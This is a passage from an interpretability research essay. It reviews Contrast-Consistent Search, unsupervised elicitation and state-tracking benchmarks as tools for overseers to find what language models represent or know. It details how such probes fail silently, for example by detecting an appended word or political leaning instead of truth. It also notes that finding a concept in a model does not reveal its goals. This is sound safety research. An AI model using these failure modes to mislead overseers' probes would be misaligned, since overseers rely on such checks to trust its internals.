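The closest precedent is Contrast-Consistent Search, or CCS, which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, designed to find out what a language model internally treats as true. They take a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and write it out twice, once with each answer. They record the model's internal state for both versions, then subtract the average "yes" state from the "yes" versions and the average "no" state from the "no" versions. A probe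 turns the two results into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that each version is true. Training the probe minimises

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Bukowski and colleagues paired two terms in much the same way in the loss they used on pendulums.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. Misleading prompts cut one model's own accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 percent but didn't reduce the accuracy of CCS. Burns and colleagues argued that the method works because few other features of a language model would satisfy the same condition.

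Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a great many properties can bring the loss to zero. If h is any property of the question that is either 1 or 0, such as whether it contains the letter k, then setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes the first term of the loss (h − h)² and the second min(h, 1 − h)², which are both zero. The proof doesn't guarantee that a simple probe can express every such property or that training will find it, so they also ran experiments.

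In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter model about film reviews and added either "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of them identified the added word perfectly instead. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion, although the researchers note that the probes may only have detected whether the same word appeared twice. The researchers expect stricter consistency conditions to have similar problems, because a capable model can represent many people's beliefs, and those beliefs can be consistent too.

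Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, brought CCS even closer to a search for invariants. If x⁺ and x⁻ are the two internal states after subtracting the averages, they look for weights w that make w · (x⁺ + x⁻) small compared with w · x⁺ and w · x⁻. One version of their method is a generalized eigenvalue problem, like Bao's. Reversing the sign of x⁻ and treating each pair as a two-point trajectory makes their ratio exactly twice the invariance ratio. On a dataset about causes and effects, the top-ranked direction encoded sentiment. The second predicted the correct answer 70 percent of the time, so a ranked list can still be useful to someone who can recognise the right entry.

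Newer methods haven't removed the problem. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a method that can match training on true labels for small standard datasets. The method did no better than guessing when the hidden rule was to prefer poems that mention the sun, which is expected, since nothing in the model would single out that rule. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS and a range of other methods on harder data and found none reliable. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, almost every method sorted them by political leaning.

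Canavan and colleagues also tried to detect malicious computer commands after training on sets that were at least 99 percent safe, and the methods that used no labels did poorly. This is similar to searching for energy in clips that nearly all have 4.9 joules. They warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people most need these methods when they have no labels to check the answers.

### Camera angles and other constants

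A proof much like the one about CCS applies to invariants. If a latent state identifies the video clip it came from, then for any assignment of numbers to clips, some function of the latent state returns the clip's number from beginning to end, and the function's invariance ratio is zero. Bao's clean pendulum clips mostly prevented this, because swings with the same energy pass through the same states and must therefore get the same number. In ordinary video, the camera angle, background colour and lighting can identify the clip.

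Testing a candidate on new clips rules out numbers that the search merely memorised, but not camera angle, which passes the test as easily as energy does. Flow alignment might help, since a camera angle doesn't generate motion, but the method fitted poorly even on Bao's clean videos.

A more dependable approach is to film the same swing from two angles and discard any candidate whose value changes. The overseer then has to know which constants are irrelevant, which makes a search that needs no labels somewhat less appealing. Another simple check, which Bao didn't run, would follow the "banana" and "shed" test. It would add a border whose colour is random but fixed within each clip, to see whether the search returns the colour before the energy.

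### When a search finds nothing

A negative result has at least three possible explanations. The environment may have no conserved quantity, the search may cover too few functions or latent directions, or the model may lack the quantity. Only the last is a finding about the model. Bao appropriately limits the negative result for damped pendulums to the polynomials that the search covered.

A negative result is stronger evidence that a model has no conserved quantity when the search rarely misses those that exist. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance beforehand that a model contains one, and the search never gives false positives. If the search finds 60 percent of the conserved quantities that exist, a negative result still leaves a 29 percent chance that the model contains one. If it finds 95 percent, the chance drops to 5 percent. Nobody knows what share the search finds in world models,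 but running it on models built to conserve a known quantity would give an estimate.

In a familiar environment, two further checks can help explain why a search found nothing. Running the same search on the recorded physical variables shows whether the environment has an invariant that the search can express in those variables. Fitting a labelled probe to the latent states shows whether the model retains that invariant. If the probe finds it, the search of the latent states missed it. Neither check is available when nobody knows which variables matter, so a negative result means very little in the situation where people would most want a search.

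### Worlds with actions, deliveries and noise

Few quantities outside a physics simulation stay constant by themselves. A warehouse that starts with 500 crates, receives 120 and ships 200 ends up with 420. What stays constant is

stock − crates received + crates shipped = 500

The same bookkeeping works for a pendulum with a motor, if one subtracts the motor's work from the energy. But a model can predict tomorrow's stock from today's without storing every past delivery, so its latent state may not contain the running totals. The search would have to calculate them from a separate record of actions and deliveries. Theft or a missing record would look like drift in the conserved quantity, and an auditor might be more interested in that drift than in the invariant itself.

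Many rules outside physics have a different problem. They fix a quantity at the same value in every trajectory, so the invariance ratio can't detect it. A chess position always has one king on each side, and the pieces on the board plus those captured always add up to 32. In double-entry bookkeeping, total debits minus total credits is always zero. The total money in a closed group of accounts is a better candidate, because transfers within the group don't change it and it differs from one group to another.

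### Running totals in language models

Nobody seems to have published a search for conserved quantities inside a language model. But researchers have tested whether language models track the things such quantities depend on. *HalluWorld* (2026) includes a task in which models count captures over 25 to 88 chess moves without seeing the board, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tests whether models reject impossible positions, such as a board with two white kings.

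The broadest recent test is StateBench, which Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal introduced in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026). It has four levels of difficulty. Variables keep their first value at the easiest level and receive new values at the next. At the third level, a new value can depend on the old one, for example through addition. At the hardest level, up to 16 variables undergo swaps, which conserve the collection of values, and resets, which can change it. None of the pretrained models they tested, including closed frontier models, reliably solved even the third level.

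Such tasks are easy for ordinary software. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) describes a test of swaps in which a text-matching rule and a small program that stored the state got all 15 documents right, taking about a quarter of a millisecond for 1,000 events.

Results on inventories and accounts are better, but they don't show that the network keeps a total internally. In *Where Should the Code Go?* (2026), GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort got the stock right in all 96 simulated cases, but it could call tools. *CaveAgent* (2026) has models manage a financial account and a smart home over 40 turns while a program stores the state. DeepSeek-V3.2 made no mistakes, and the models that did scored between 81.3 and 98.7 percent. Storing the state in a program helps overseers because anyone can read the balance and check that it adds up.

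A model may give a correct running count in its answers without keeping one internally. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models number each record in a ledger while their earlier answers remain visible, so a model can read its last number and add one.

A model may not keep a running internal state to search. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that the models it examined don't update their record of objects as they read, and gather the relevant facts only when they reach the question. The models also mark a removed object as removed everywhere, so taking an apple out of one box could wrongly suppress an apple in another. A search that compared internal states after each sentence might find no conserved total, even if the model could correctly answer a question about the total.

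*ControlJEPA* (2026) describes a language model as a dynamical system in which each new word changes the hidden state, and notes that ordinary training puts no explicit constraint on the path the state takes. In this description, each word acts on the state from outside, so a search would have to treat the text as a record of actions. The description also simplifies transformers, which use their internal states for all the earlier words. Recurrent designs such as Gated DeltaNet, which carry a state forward from word to word, would be a more natural place to start.

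Labelled probes have already revealed more in board games. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) uses them on OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on Othello games, to read whether a move is legal and, if not, which rule it breaks. But someone has to know the rules of Othello to label the data used to train those probes.

### Knowing the rules and having a goal

Finding an invariant of the environment in a system's world model doesn't directly reveal the system's goals. Two agents could plan with the same pendulum model, with the same energy function, even if one was trained to balance the pendulum upright and the other to bring it to rest. A reader made a similar objection to Ruthenis's *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*. Ruthenis agreed that "having a concept for something doesn't mean caring about it", and explained that he wanted to use the concepts to build a different agent that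 would care about them.

Finding an accurate internal total in a bookkeeping agent would be good evidence that the agent understands accounts. It would not show what the agent was going to do with them, since an embezzler also has to know that the books must balance in order to hide the missing money.
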